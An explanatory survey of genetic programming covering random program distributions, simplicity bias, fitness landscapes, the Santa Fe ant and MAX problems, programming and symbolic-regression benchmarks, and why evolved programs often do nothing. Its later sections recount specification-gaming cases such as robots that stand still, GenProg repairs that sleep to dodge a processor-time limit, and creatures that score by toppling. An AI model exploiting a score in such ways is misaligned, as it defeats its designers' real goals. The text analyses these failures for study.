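The argument relies on instructions that can overwrite the inputs. Many linear systems prevent this by keeping the inputs in registers that a program can read but not change. If the one-bit machine had a fifth instruction, READ, that reloaded the original input, the last CLEAR, SET or READ in a program would determine whether the output depends on the input. That instruction would be READ one time in three, so as programs get longer, the share that use their input would settle at a third instead of falling towards zero.

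Constant programs remain common in systems of this type. Hu, Ochoa and Banzhaf (2022), in *Phenotype Search Trajectory Networks for Linear Genetic Programming*, studied programs of six instructions with three read-only inputs. Two further registers, both FALSE at the start, stored results, and one of them was the output. There are 200 possible instructions, so there are 200⁶, or 6.4 × 10¹³, programs but only 256 behaviours. In a random sample of a billion programs, almost 109 million always returned FALSE, the most common behaviour, whereas an even split would have given each behaviour about 3.9 million. Programs that always return TRUE must be almost as common, because the last instruction to write to the output register is as likely to be NAND as AND, and as likely to be NOR as OR, and either swap reverses the answer. FALSE is more common only because one program in 64 never writes to the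 output register, which therefore stays FALSE.

Trees also have protected inputs, in effect, because every leaf that names an input reads its original value. A large random tree is less likely to be constant if it has a leaf close to the root, since each function above a leaf may cancel the leaf's effect. Langdon notes that most random trees are lopsided, with roughly a 50% chance of a leaf near the root.

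In *And/Or trees*, Broutin and Mailler (2015) proved a theorem about this for trees whose branching points are AND or OR at random, and whose leaves are random inputs or their negations. If the nearest leaf moves ever further from the root as the trees grow, the chances of "always true" and "always false" each approach one half, and the chance of any other behaviour approaches zero. This happens with perfectly balanced trees. If some leaf stays near the root, at least one non-constant behaviour has a probability that does not shrink to zero as the trees grow. Trees whose shapes are drawn uniformly from all binary shapes are in this second group.

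This agrees with the higher proportion of constants that Langdon and Poli found among full trees, although their primitive set was slightly different. Their full trees in the six-input experiments had at most 255 nodes, while the theorem describes what happens as size grows without limit. For trees of the size that starts a run, a better estimate than "almost all" is that between a fifth and a third are constants.

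On a reversible machine, every instruction can be run backwards, so no two memory states ever merge. If the one-bit machine loses CLEAR and SET, only NOP and TOGGLE remain, and half of its programs return the input while the other half flip it. Langdon (2018) showed in *The Distribution of Reversible Functions is Normal* that as random programs for a reversible machine get longer, all the functions the machine can perform become equally likely.

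Making programs reversible removes the excess of programs that compute constants, but solutions are still rare. A long random reversible program with one spare memory line has a 2⁻⁶⁴ chance, or about 5 × 10⁻²⁰, of computing the six-input multiplexer. Short programs are far more likely to compute it. Langdon tested at least 100 million random circuits at each length, with no spare lines, and found that the chance peaked at about one in 10 million for circuits of ten gates.

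Programs with loops are harder to analyse. Limited experiments in Langdon (1999) suggested that the scores of programs that repeat steps or act on their surroundings also settle into a fixed distribution. In a simple machine language that allows jumps, many random programs never finish. The chance that a program of L instructions halts is of the order of 1/√L.

All these results describe programs drawn at random, but selection favours programs that keep the information they need, as it did in Langdon's long runs with linear programs.

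### The bias towards simple outputs

Constants are the extreme case of a wider pattern in which more programs compute simple functions than complex ones. Langdon (2003), in *How many Good Programs are there?*, found that most linear programs that are not constant compute simple functions. To measure the pattern, Hu and colleagues defined the complexity of a behaviour as the smallest number of instructions needed to produce it, not counting instructions with no effect. In their sample of a billion programs, one behaviour that needs a single instruction appeared 46 million times, two that need four instructions appeared 3,130 and 772 times, and 17 of the 256 behaviours never appeared.

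Broutin and Mailler worked out how steep the decline is for binary trees of AND and OR drawn uniformly at random. If there are k inputs and the smallest tree for a behaviour has L leaves, the probability that a very large random tree has that behaviour shrinks in proportion to 1/kᴸ⁺¹ as k increases. The constant behaviours, always true and always false, count as L = 0. With many inputs, each extra leaf that a behaviour requires therefore makes it rarer by a factor of about k.

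*Input–output maps are strongly biased towards simple outputs* (Dingle, Camargo and Louis, 2018) argues that something similar holds for a wide range of systems that turn inputs into outputs by a fixed rule. In genetic programming, the input would be a program's text, the output its behaviour, and the rule the interpreter that runs it. The paper's measure of simplicity is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given output on a general-purpose computer. A string of a thousand zeros has low complexity because a short program can print it, while a string of a thousand coin tosses almost certainly has high complexity.

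Their argument is about codes. Suppose the rule itself has a short description. A computer could then apply it to every input, list the outputs with their probabilities, and give each output a code word, with the shortest codes for the commonest outputs. A standard coding method gives an output of probability P a code of about 1 + log₂(1/P) bits, so an output that arises from one input in eight gets 4 bits. The rule plus the code word is a complete description of the output. A common output must therefore have a short description, and an output with no short description must be rare. In symbols,

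P(x) ≲ 2^(−a × K(x) − b)

where P(x) is the probability that a random input produces x, K(x) is an estimate of the complexity of x, and a and b are constants that depend on the system. If a is 1, each additional bit of complexity halves the highest probability an output can have.

Nobody can calculate Kolmogorov complexity exactly, so Dingle and colleagues estimated it by how well a compression method shrinks the output. They found the predicted decline in models of RNA folding, the body's daily rhythm and financial trading, and in a set of rules for drawing plant shapes. Half of all inputs produced only 3% of the outputs for the plant rules, and less than 0.1% for RNA folding. *Generic predictions of output probability based on complexities of inputs and outputs* (2019) reports the same decline for a simple machine that reads one string and writes another, tested on all 2³⁰ inputs of length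 30.

The bound is only an upper limit, so it prevents any one complex output from being common but allows simple outputs to be rare. It also doesn't imply that a random input will usually produce something simple, since there may be so many complex outputs that together they are more likely than the simple ones.

It also fails for some systems. When Dingle and colleagues used a table of random numbers as the rule, most inputs still led to a few outputs, but those outputs were no simpler than the rest. Because the rule itself was complex, a short code word no longer amounted to a short description. *Multiclass classification utilising an estimated algorithmic probability prior* (2022) explains that an arbitrarily complex rule can give any output any probability. A separate problem is that compression methods wrongly rate outputs as complex if they look random but come from a short formula,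 as the digits of π do. According to *Exploring Simplicity Bias in 1D Dynamical Systems* (2024), it is still undecided which systems show the bias.

A function that is simple to describe can still be rare among programs, which matters when choosing a primitive set. Computing parity, for example, only requires counting the true inputs and checking whether the total is even. Yet the two parity functions were the rarest of all the three-input functions that Langdon and Poli sampled, because expressing them with AND, OR, NAND and NOR takes comparatively large trees. Adding XOR to the set makes those trees much smaller.

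## Does the search do better than guessing?

Selection does better than guessing only if programs close to a good program tend to score well too. If all the scores in a program space were shuffled among the programs, a run could still pick its best programs as parents, but their children would score no better than programs drawn at random. How closely children's scores are related to their parents' scores depends on the task, the primitive set and the way the system varies programs.

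### Fitness landscapes

Researchers often picture this link as a fitness landscape. Each program is a point on a map, its height is its score, and its neighbours are the programs one change away. The simplest search method, hill climbing, starts at a random point, then repeatedly tries a neighbour and moves there if it is higher. If the landscape is one smooth hill, this reaches the top quickly.

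Most landscapes are less helpful. A local optimum is a program that scores higher than all its neighbours but lower than the best program. The constant program that led Langdon and Banzhaf's million-generation run acted like one. A plateau is a region where neighbouring programs have equal scores, so the scores don't show which way to move. Six-input parity is mostly plateau, because most random programs get the same score. A landscape is deceptive if the uphill steps lead away from the best programs, and selection can then do worse than guessing.

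Comparing the search to a map has limits. A map has two dimensions, but a program of 50 nodes can change in hundreds of ways. Crossover needs two parents, so the programs it can produce from one parent depend on the rest of the population. Langdon also points out that recoding the same problem can create new local peaks.

In the 1990s, Wolpert and Macready published the No Free Lunch theorem, which states that all searches that never test a candidate twice do equally well when averaged over every possible way of assigning scores to candidates. So no method beats guessing on every problem, and anyone who claims that genetic programming works has to say on which problems. The theorem doesn't imply that genetic programming fails on tasks people care about, because the scores in those tasks are far from random. For example, two programs with the same behaviour always get the same score.

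### The ant on the Santa Fe trail

The best-studied comparison with guessing uses Koza's simulated ant. Wilson and Kaur (2013) describe the standard set-up in *How Santa Fe Ants Evolve*. The ant starts in the top left corner of a 32-by-32 grid, facing east. A winding trail covers 144 cells, of which 89 contain food and 55 are empty. An ant that walks off one edge reappears at the opposite edge.

The terminals are Move, Left and Right. The function IfFoodAhead runs its first branch if the next cell contains food and its second branch otherwise, while Prog2 and Prog3 run two or three branches in order. Each move or turn uses one unit of energy, and in most studies the ant starts with 600 units. The evaluator runs the whole tree in a loop until the energy is gone or the food is eaten. The score is the number of pellets eaten, and there is only one fitness case.

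*Solving the Artificial Ant on the Santa Fe Trail Problem*, by Christensen and Oppacher, gives exact counts for small programs. The other rows in the table below combine tree counts with Langdon's figures for random search.

| Nodes | Programs | Solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10 | 636,843 | 0 |
| 11 | 2,554,416 | 12 |
| 12 | 13,712,490 | 48 |
| 18 | 3.3 × 10¹¹ | roughly 4 million |
| 50 | 4.2 × 10³⁵ | roughly 7 × 10²⁹ |

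The twelve shortest solutions are variants of one program. Its root is a Prog3 whose three branches can be rotated, and it contains two turns that can each be left or right, which gives 3 × 2 × 2 = 12. There are 9.4 × 10⁷⁶⁸ programs with 1,000 nodes, but the number of solutions grows almost as fast as the number of programs. About one program in 213,000 is a solution at 11 nodes, one in 90,000 at 18 nodes, and one in a million at 500 nodes.

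### Counting the work

The usual way to compare methods is by computational effort, the number of programs a method must evaluate to have a 99% chance of finding a solution. A run of genetic programming may fail, so the measure allows for repeated runs:

effort = evaluations per run × ln(0.01) / ln(1 − P)

where P is the chance that one run succeeds. If a run evaluates 10,000 programs and succeeds one time in ten, reaching 99% takes 44 runs, or 440,000 evaluations. For random search, each guess is a run of its own. If one program in N is a solution, the effort is about 4.6 × N.

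| Method | Evaluations for a 99% chance |
|---|---|
| Random trees made by ramped half-and-half | 15,000,000 |
| Random trees of 500 nodes | 4,700,000 |
| Random trees of 50 nodes | 2,700,000 |
| Koza's genetic programming | 450,000 |
| Simulated annealing, which accepts some downhill steps | 435,000 |
| Genetic programming with subtree mutation | 426,000 |
| Random trees of 18 nodes | 400,000 |
| Strict hill climbing | 186,000 |
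| Evolutionary programming: mutation only, with a size limit | 136,000 |

These figures come from Langdon's 2004 slides. Christensen and Oppacher quote the same research for random trees of 18 nodes but give 450,000, the same as Koza's result. The difference doesn't matter much, because they estimate an error of about 20% in the random-search figure and say that the 95% confidence interval for typical genetic programming results spans about a factor of two. They add that effort figures based on few runs tend to be too low.

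On this task, genetic programming did about as well as guessing programs of the right length. It did about 33 times better than guessing by ramped half-and-half, the usual method for creating its first generation. Much of what the search did was overcome a poor starting distribution.

The guesser at 18 nodes also has an unfair advantage, because someone first had to find out that 18 was a good length. Christensen and Oppacher therefore calculated the effort for a guesser that starts with the smallest trees, never repeats one, and moves up a size when it has tried them all. It tests all 636,843 trees of up to ten nodes and then about 814,000 with eleven, for a total of 1,450,955. They also measured the effort for standard genetic programming over thousands of runs and got 440,000, about a third of the guesser's total, although the 440,000 leaves out the work of finding good settings.

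The hill-climbing result depends heavily on the size of the changes. Strict hill climbing needed 186,000 evaluations with one rule for sizing the new subtrees and 738,000 with another.

### Why the ant is hard

Langdon and Poli examined small programs exhaustively and sampled larger ones. They found a rugged landscape, with plateaus split by deep valleys and many local and global optima. A solution eats all 89 pellets, but changing any single node of an 11-node solution, the shortest kind, leaves a program that eats at most 36 and usually fewer than 24. A search can therefore reach a program one change away from a solution and find only a mediocre score. Many programs with middling scores also have no neighbour that scores higher.

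Crossover should work well if solutions consist of small pieces that each raise the score, because selection can then collect the pieces one by one. Langdon and Poli tested this by averaging the scores of all programs that share a pattern, such as a particular tree shape with some of its nodes fixed. The landscape is deceptive, in that the tree shapes with the highest averages contained no solutions, and some components of real solutions had below-average scores. For the simplest solutions, a pattern has to include a large part of the program before its average rises above the rest.

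Wilson and Kaur argue that structure and score are more closely related than they seem. They classify programs by the instructions an ant carries out in a given situation, which leaves out inert code. Two trees that look different may respond identically to empty surroundings, and more than 90% of the grid is empty. In a sample of 90,000 random programs, the average score rose with the number of different cells the ant visited. Ants with a long response to empty surroundings wandered more or less at random. Most ants with a short response circled over the same few cells and scored poorly, but most of the high scorers also had short responses that did not make them circle. Wilson and Kaur used these regularities to design a new form of crossover and a new function set, both of which made the task easier.

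Their finding also shows that the score rewards an ant for covering a lot of ground, whether or not it follows the trail. An ant that visited 500 of the 1,024 cells without ever checking for food would eat about 43 pellets on average, more than any program one change away from an 11-node solution. Langdon remarks that the wrap-around grid and the time limit give "dumb" programs high scores.

Changing the score can reduce the problem. In another study, Langdon made the ant follow the trail in approximately the right order. A simple genetic programming system then performed about three times better.

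### A search through small trees

Christensen and Oppacher cut the best published effort from 136,000 to 20,696, a factor of 6.6, which they round to seven. They replaced evolution with a systematic search that turns good small programs into new functions.

The search begins by testing all 21 trees of up to three nodes. With either of the two best, the ant eats 11 pellets and moves forward whenever there is food ahead. The two trees differ only in one node, X, which sets what the ant does when there isn't. The search turns the shared part into a function, If-Food-Ahead-Move(X), and adds it to the primitive set. This reduces the effort for guessing from 1,450,955 to 227,623.

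The procedure then repeats. With the new function available, four trees of five nodes tie for the best score. Turning their leaves into arguments gives four candidate functions, and the effort ranges from 18,664 to 81,055 depending on which is added. The first candidate happened to be the best, so Christensen and Oppacher also devised a rule that does not rely on luck: they test small trees built with each candidate and keep the candidate that gives the best score. One more round produces a third function, which makes solutions of only seven nodes possible. The total of 20,696 includes all the preliminary work.

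This search still relies on the score, but only to decide what programs should be made of, and guesses the rest. The new functions also helped genetic programming. With two of them, its effort fell to 43,000, including the effort of finding them.

Christensen and Oppacher tested the method only on the ant. They doubt that it would help where exact solutions are extremely rare. They also doubt that it would help in symbolic regression with random constants, because the constants make the set of possible leaves practically infinite.

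### The MAX problem

The MAX problem gives a very different result. The task is to find the tree with the largest value that can be built from only addition, multiplication and the constant 0.5, with at most D levels of functions. There are no inputs and no data, so the evaluator runs each tree once and uses the tree's value as its score.

The answer is easy to work out by hand. With D = 5, the lowest functions should add, because 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 but 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The next level should also add, giving 2. The level above can use either function, since 2 + 2 and 2 × 2 are both 4. From there on only multiplication will do, giving 16 and then 256. In general,

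largest value = 4^(2^(D−3))

A guesser who knew that the tree must be full would choose between two functions at each of 31 branching points, which makes 2³¹ possible trees. Sixteen of them are optimal, because four of those points can hold either function, so each guess has a one in 134 million chance of success. With D = 8, the chance is about one in 10⁶⁷.

Langdon estimates that the time genetic programming needs grows in proportion to 2^(2D), so each extra level roughly quadruples it. Going from D = 5 to D = 8 multiplies the work of evolution by 64 and the work of guessing by about 10⁵⁹. The search succeeds because it can improve a tree step by step. In successful runs, the number of improvements made before reaching the optimum was close to the number of functions in the tree.

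Early in a run, however, selection favors the wrong operation. While values are small, addition scores higher than multiplication, so the population loses its multiplications, including those near the root, where the best tree needs them. It regains them slowly because crossover rarely cuts near the root, and the depth limit and strong selection let only immediate improvements survive. Langdon ran populations of 200 for 500 generations, with almost all children made by crossover and none by mutation. The covariance in the first few generations between score and the number of multiplications near the root predicted which runs would fail many generations later.

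Mathematicians have since proved running times for simpler searches on the MAX problem. These searches keep a single program, change it at random, and accept the new version if it scores at least as well. According to *Computational Complexity Analysis of Genetic Programming* (2018), one such method needs on the order of n log n steps on average, where n is the largest number of nodes the depth limit allows. Since n roughly doubles with each level, the running time grows exponentially with the depth limit. At the time, nobody had an equivalent proof for crossover, although the MAX problem was originally designed to study it.

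Dang, Kalkreuth and Opris (2026), in *Runtime Analysis of Cartesian Genetic Programming on Max*, proved that storing programs as graphs changes this. A Cartesian program can reuse the value 4 wherever it needs it, so the number of functions in the best one is proportional to D. The tree needs 2ᴰ − 1 functions, which is over a million with 20 levels. Dang and colleagues showed that a one-program search over graphs takes at most on the order of (log n)⁹ steps, or (log n)⁸ if the constant is 2 or more.

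This is an exponential improvement for very large problems, but the proof guarantees little for small ones. With natural logarithms, and ignoring the unknown constant factors, (log n)⁹ stays larger than n log n until the tree has about 200 billion nodes. However, (log n)⁹ is only an upper bound, so the real search may be much faster. The proof also requires a constant of at least 1, which excludes 0.5, and constants below 1 make the problem harder for systems that use crossover.

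### Programming exercises

Two suites of programming exercises are closer to ordinary software. Helmuth and Spector published the first, now called PSB1, in 2015. It has 29 problems from introductory programming courses, such as reading a whole number and a decimal number and printing their sum. Helmuth and Kelly published PSB2 in 2021. Its 25 problems are designed to be harder, and include scoring a game of bowling. The search receives example inputs with the correct outputs, and a run succeeds only if its program also passes tests not used in the search.

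In the original 2015 experiments, a system that used lexicase selection to evolve programs in the Push language solved 22 of the 29 PSB1 problems at least once in 100 runs. Nearly every run solved the easiest problem, but on many others fewer than one run in ten succeeded. These rates are out of date, but they show how much the method's success varies, even among exercises that a beginning programmer could do.

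*Choose Your Programming Copilot* (Sobania, Briesch and Rothlauf, 2022) compared genetic programming with GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant that then ran on the language model Codex. On standard benchmark problems, Copilot performed about as well as genetic programming had in published results. Copilot was more practical because it worked from a description in words and answered quickly, while genetic programming needed many worked examples and long runs, and often produced bloated code that was hard to read. Later models have far surpassed Codex, so language models and genetic programming are no longer roughly tied in 2026.

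Language models and genetic programming also don't start with quite the same information. A language model works from a description in words, which often reveals the method, whereas genetic programming has to infer the method from examples. Many textbook exercises also have published solutions, which may be in the language model's training data.

### Fitting formulas

Genetic programming has a stronger record in symbolic regression, where a slightly wrong formula still gets a good score and small changes can improve it. La Cava and colleagues (2021) compared 14 symbolic regression methods on 252 problems in the SRBench benchmark. The methods that did best on real-world data combined evolutionary search with other techniques, such as numerical tuning of the constants. Aldeia and colleagues (2025) updated the benchmark with nearly twice as many methods and found that none was best on every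 dataset.

Beating other methods doesn't prove that the search is efficient. Kronberger and colleagues used a list of distinct formulas, short enough to search completely, to compare genetic programming with random draws from the list on data about flow in rough pipes and the motion of galaxies. Genetic programming explored only a small fraction of the distinct formulas, and many of its evaluations were of formulas equivalent to ones it had already tried. Testing each formula on the list once would avoid this repetition, but that is practical only for short formulas.

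Language models have a different advantage in symbolic regression, because they may have memorized the formula. Shojaee and colleagues (2025) built LLM-SRBench to reduce the effect of memorization. Its 239 problems include familiar equations rewritten in unfamiliar forms and new ones with invented terms. The best system recovered the right formula in 31.5% of cases. The tests used small or older models, including GPT-4o mini and an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, so the result is a poor guide to what 2026 models can do.

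## Why does doing nothing so often win?

Evolutionary searches sometimes end with a robot that stands still, a classifier that answers "no" to everything, or a program that sleeps. Such a program can win for three reasons. First, clumsy action may lose more points than it gains, so a score of zero beats every early attempt. Second, programs that do nothing or always give the same output are easy to generate at random, so the first population usually contains some. Third, programs partway between doing nothing and doing the job well may score below zero, and selection then removes them before they can evolve into better ones.

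### Action that costs more than it earns

Suppose someone wants a robot that collects items scattered around a room. It earns 1 point for each item and loses 0.2 points for each collision:

score = items − 0.2 × collisions

This looks reasonable, since a robot that collects ten items and has five collisions scores 9. But a run starts with random programs, which mostly drive into walls. If they average 0.05 items and three collisions per trial, their average score is 0.05 − 0.6 = −0.55, while a robot that never moves scores 0.

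Moving scores better than doing nothing only if the robot collects more than one item for every five collisions. At three collisions per trial, it must collect more than 0.6 items, which is twelve times what a typical random program collects. If the person lowered the penalty to less than about 0.017 points per collision, the typical random program would beat the null program.

*Flies as Ship Captains?* (2016) tested the effect of the penalty directly by evolving simulated animals that were rewarded for walking and penalized for colliding, and varying the ratio of penalty to reward. At high ratios, the animals stayed where they were. At low ratios, they kept walking and ignored nearly all collisions. They evolved to stop at a visual cue that signals a collision only at ratios of 2 and 3.

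Robots also learn to stand still under reinforcement learning, which usually adjusts a single controller gradually to increase its reward. There is no population for null programs to take over, so the score alone must be enough to cause inaction. *Controlling the Solo12 Quadruped Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes training a four-legged robot with a reward for moving at a commanded speed and a set of penalties. The robot could learn to ignore the command and stand still, because that kept several of the penalties low. The engineers prevented this by starting the penalties at zero and raising them slowly.

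In *Advanced Skills by Learning Locomotion and Local Navigation End-to-End* (2022), a robot received its main reward at the end of a trial, for reaching a target. It also received penalties throughout the trial, which were larger when it walked. It learned to wait until the last moment and then run.

A score without penalties can produce a tie, though it doesn't make the null program win. Nelson, Barlow and Doitsidis (2008), in *Fitness functions in evolutionary robotics*, give the example of a robot that must find objects and carry them to a nest, and is scored on how many are there at the end. A random program is very unlikely to deliver any. If the whole first population scores 0, selection can't favour any program and the search can't start. Roboticists call this the bootstrap problem. A small penalty for energy use, collisions or program size would then break the tie in favour of whichever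 program does least.

Ties are also common in searches that start from a nearly working program. GenProg, a genetic programming system that repairs faulty software, scores each candidate repair by the tests it passes. According to the lecture *Automated Program Repair*, about 99% of GenProg's candidates have identical test results.

### From 5% to nearly all in three generations

How fast would null programs spread among the collecting robots? Assume that 5% of the first population are null programs, that no program scores above zero, and that the computer makes every child by exact copying. With tournaments of seven, a null program wins unless all seven of the programs drawn are active ones. If p is the share of null programs,

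share in the next generation = 1 − (1 − p)⁷

| Generation | Share of null programs | Number in a population of 500 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 25 |
| 1 | 30% | 151 |
| 2 | 92% | 460 |
| 3 | all but about one in 44 million | 500 |

Since tournaments ignore the size of the gap between scores, active programs that averaged −0.01 would disappear as fast as programs that averaged −0.55.

The starting share matters little too. A single null program among 500 grows to 1.4% of the population after one generation, then to 9%, 50% and 99% in the next three. There is about a one in a thousand chance that no tournament draws it in the first generation and it dies out. Smaller tournaments slow the process but don't change the outcome. With tournaments of two, a 5% share becomes 34% after three generations and 96% after six.

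### What variation and luck change

Real runs make most children by crossover, so many children of null programs are not null. Suppose only half the children of null programs are null, and active parents never have null children. The share of null programs then rises from 5% to 15%, then to 34% and 47%, and levels off just below half.

This leaves many active programs in the population, but they have almost no descendants. An active program becomes a parent only if all seven programs in its tournament are active, which happens less than 1% of the time when half the population is null. Nearly every active program is therefore an altered child of a null program, and selection discards it a generation later.

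By the same arithmetic, null programs that start as a small share of the population will spread as long as more than one in seven of their children are also null. Crossover would have to be very destructive to prevent this, especially in large programs, where most cuts land in inert code.

A competent program that reliably collects two items with three collisions scores +1.4 and wins every tournament it enters. With exact copying, it spreads as the single null program did, from one in 500 to 99% of the population in four generations, and the null programs disappear. The outcome therefore depends on whether such a program appears, either in the first population or later among the altered children of null programs.

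An active program that scores well by luck does less to stop null programs from spreading than a competent one does. Suppose each program gets one trial from a new random starting point, every active program has three collisions, and one active program in 20 happens to run into an item. That program scores +0.4 and beats the null programs in that generation, but its copies start somewhere else and are no more likely to run into an item than other active programs. Under exact copying, the share of null programs still rises from 5% to 22%, 64%, 88% and 96% in successive generations, so the lucky programs delay the takeover by only a generation or two. If every trial began from the same place, the copies would run into the item too, and the lucky program would spread as if it were competent.

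### How easily chance builds a program that does nothing

Suppose the robot's primitive set has three terminals, Move, Left and Right, and functions that run their branches one after another. A program without a Move turns on the spot. It collects nothing and hits nothing, so it scores 0 just like a program that takes no action at all. If every leaf is equally likely to be any of the three terminals,

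chance that a tree with k leaves contains no Move = (2/3)ᵏ

This gives 44% for two leaves, 20% for four, 6% for seven and 0.2% for fifteen. A population with many small trees could easily start with more than the 5% assumed above. If the primitive set also has tests, a longer program can stand still because its only Move is in a branch that never runs. Constant programs are also common, as the counts of random Boolean trees showed.

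A search that evolves a robot's body as well as its program can produce bodies that cannot move. *Environmental regulation using Plasticoding for the evolution of robots* (2020) evolved robots on flat and tilted ground and scored them by speed. A robot that moves on a slope may fall down it, and a body without joints avoids that risk. The researchers discouraged jointless bodies by giving a speed of exactly zero a score of −0.1.

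Most first populations contain constant programs, but selection usually removes them, so being common is not enough for a program to win. Selection would also remove a robot that stands still if the typical active robot scored above zero. Having many null programs ensures that one is available as soon as the score favours it, but the takeover arithmetic shows that a single copy is usually enough.

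Supply matters more when several kinds of program score well. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2020), a collection of anecdotes from researchers, describes how Richard Watson and Sevan Ficici evolved simple two-wheeled robots to drive towards a light. A well-known design does this with small steering corrections, but many of the evolved robots spun towards the light in loops. Watson and Ficici found that settings that produce spinning fill an extremely large part of the search space, while the well-known design needs a delicate balance and fills a tiny part. However, the spinning robots also worked better at high speeds and got stuck in corners less often, so the abundance of spinning settings may not be the only reason they won.

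### Why the search stays there

Once null programs dominate, the search has to find a useful program among their descendants. The invented figures in this table illustrate the difficulty.

| What the robot does | Items | Collisions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stands still | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Drives straight ahead | 0.05 | 3 | −0.55 |
| Drives, and turns away from some walls | 0.2 | 2 | −0.2 |
| Drives, and turns away from every wall | 0.3 | 0 | +0.3 |
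| Also steers towards items | 5 | 0 | +5 |

The last robot is far better than the first, but the second and third score worse than standing still. On a fitness landscape, standing still is a local optimum with a valley around it.

Suppose that crossing the valley takes two changes, and each occurs in one child in 1,000. If a program with only one of them could survive and multiply, a population of 500 would need about four generations to get both. If selection removes that program at once, both changes have to occur in the same child, which happens once in a million children, or once in 2,000 generations.

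This estimate is too pessimistic when the changes can come in an order that never lowers the score. A program that stands still but already contains code for turning away from walls scores 0, like any other null program, so selection doesn't remove it. A single change that makes it drive would raise its score to +0.3. But selection doesn't favour the wall-turning code while the robot stands still, so the code can just as easily disappear again.

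*Evolution of Swarm Robotics Systems with Novelty Search* (2013) describes runs stuck at this kind of local optimum. The researchers evolved groups of robots that had limited energy and had to share a resource. Ten of 30 runs never scored much higher than their random first populations. In some of these runs, the robots moved slowly in small circles and only one survived. In others, all the robots stayed almost motionless until their energy ran out. Slower wheels use less energy, so the robots lasted longer and the score rose slightly. The researchers judged that once a run begins to converge on saving energy, it may need many generations to escape, and may never escape.

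A body can also score well by falling over. In the early 1990s, Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures made of connected blocks and scored them by their average speed over the ground during ten simulated seconds. Lehman and colleagues report that the creatures became tall and rigid and gained speed by toppling, which required no working limbs. Sims had to let each creature settle before measuring its movement.

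Thirty years later, similar towers appeared in *Evolution and learning in differentiable robots* (2024), where evolution shaped the bodies and a separate method trained each body to move. Once a tower has appeared, a slightly taller one falls slightly farther, so each small increase in height improves the score. A robot that walks needs a more stable shape and a different arrangement of motors, and to compete it must travel as far as its parent falls. The paper concludes that it is easier to keep evolving taller robots than to switch to walking.

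### When the output is an answer

A classifier or a formula has no walls to hit, but its scores can have the same structure. Suppose that 1,000 fitness cases include 50 positives, such as patients with a disease, and 950 negatives. A program that always answers "no" is right 950 times. Each positive that a program finds adds one correct answer, and each false alarm takes one away:

accuracy = (950 + positives found − false alarms) / 1,000

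| Program | Positives found | False alarms | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers "no" | 0 | 0 | 95% |
| Flags 100 cases at random | 5 | 95 | 86% |
| Finds most positives | 40 | 60 | 93% |
| Finds most positives, with fewer false alarms | 40 | 30 | 96% |

Flagging cases at random, like driving into walls, scores worse than doing nothing. A program gains by flagging cases only if more than half of its flags are right, and only one case in 20 is positive. The program in the third row finds 80% of the patients and would probably be useful to a doctor, but it scores lower than a program that finds none.

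In regression, the safe answer is the average. If f is the program's output and t the right answer,

mean squared error = Var(t) + Var(f) − 2 × Cov(f, t) + (mean of f − mean of t)²

A program that always returns the mean of the right answers has no variance and no covariance with them, so its error is exactly Var(t), the variance of the right answers. If a program's outputs vary, their variance, Var(f), adds to its error, and this is offset only if the outputs rise and fall with the right answers. If the outputs have the same mean and variance as the right answers, their correlation with the right answers must exceed 0.5 for the program to beat the constant. With a correlation of 0.4, the program's error is 1.2 times Var(t).

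Finding x² + x + 1 from 21 points is a harsh example of this. The program x has a correlation of 0.88 with the right answers, but it is too low at every point, so its mean squared error is 1.97. The best constant, about 1.37, has an error of 0.47. Selection compares the programs as they are, so it favors the constant, even though adding a suitable constant to x would reduce its error to 0.11.

### Programs that slept and a creature that was a tower

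Weimer (2013), in *Advances in Automated Program Repair and a Call to Arms*, lists some of the stranger programs GenProg produced, including ones that "sleep forever". One way to catch a program that repeats the same steps endlessly is to limit its processor time. A sleeping program uses none, so it never reaches the limit, but it never finishes its job either. The person who set the limit wanted programs that finish promptly, and processor time was only a stand-in for that.

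Lehman and colleagues tell the same story, but Weimer is one of their co-authors, so the two accounts count as one source. Neither account includes the number of programs that slept or whether those programs passed their other tests.

Peter Krcah bred simulated creatures to jump as high as possible, scoring them by the greatest height their centre of gravity reached. Most runs produced creatures about 15 cm tall that jumped about 7 cm off the ground, but occasionally the winner was a tall, motionless tower. If a jumper's centre of gravity starts halfway up its body, it reaches about 15 cm at the top of a jump. A uniform column 30 cm tall has its centre of gravity at that height without moving, so a taller column scores higher than the jumper.

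Krcah then measured the height reached by whichever block had started closest to the ground instead, so a motionless tower would score nothing. Some of the new creatures scored almost ten times better than before, but they weren't jumping either. They had a few large blocks on top of a long pole, and they kicked off and fell head first, which swung the foot of the pole into the air.

The tower won for a different reason than the motionless collecting robot, which only avoids penalties. Krcah's first measure rewarded the height a body has before it does anything, so the tower earned a high positive score by standing still, and removing penalties would not have changed that.

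### How often does this happen?

Lehman and colleagues gathered their cases by asking for anecdotes on mailing lists for researchers who study evolution in computers. They received 90 submissions and chose 32 for what they call a "greatest hits" collection. The anecdotes cover the work of more than 50 researchers, and the people who submitted the chosen ones became co-authors.

The collection is good evidence that badly chosen scores produce degenerate solutions. The accounts are first-hand and come from separate groups that used different systems over several decades. But the collection can't show how often this happens, because nobody counted the runs in which nothing odd occurred. It could look the same whether contributors saw such a result in one run out of ten or one out of 10,000. The organisers selected 32 of 90 stories, but that fraction isn't a failure rate either. Many of the stories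 aren't about failures, and two of the collection's four categories are solutions that exceeded expectations and solutions that resemble those in nature.

The call also asked for surprises, so it probably missed many ordinary cases of inaction, such as a robot that just stands still. Lehman and colleagues think that a gap between the intended and the actual target of selection is probably the most common way that digital evolution surprises people. We can't get a rate per run from this informed judgement about surprises.

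Published experiments have the opposite bias. Nelson and colleagues surveyed research on evolved robots and found that papers generally report success, while most failed attempts probably never appear in print. The experiment with robot groups reported all its runs, so it is better evidence of how often doing nothing wins than either the anecdotes or the published successes. At most a third of its runs ended with nearly motionless robots, but it covered only one task and one score.

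### When doing nothing is right

Sometimes the null program is the best one. Suppose a trade costs 0.2% in fees and no rule in the program space earns more than 0.1% per trade before fees. The best rule then never trades, and a run that returns it has worked. Similarly, if a classifier's inputs contain no information about which patients are ill, and a missed case counts as much as a false alarm, the classifier can do no better than answer "no" for all 1,000 patients.

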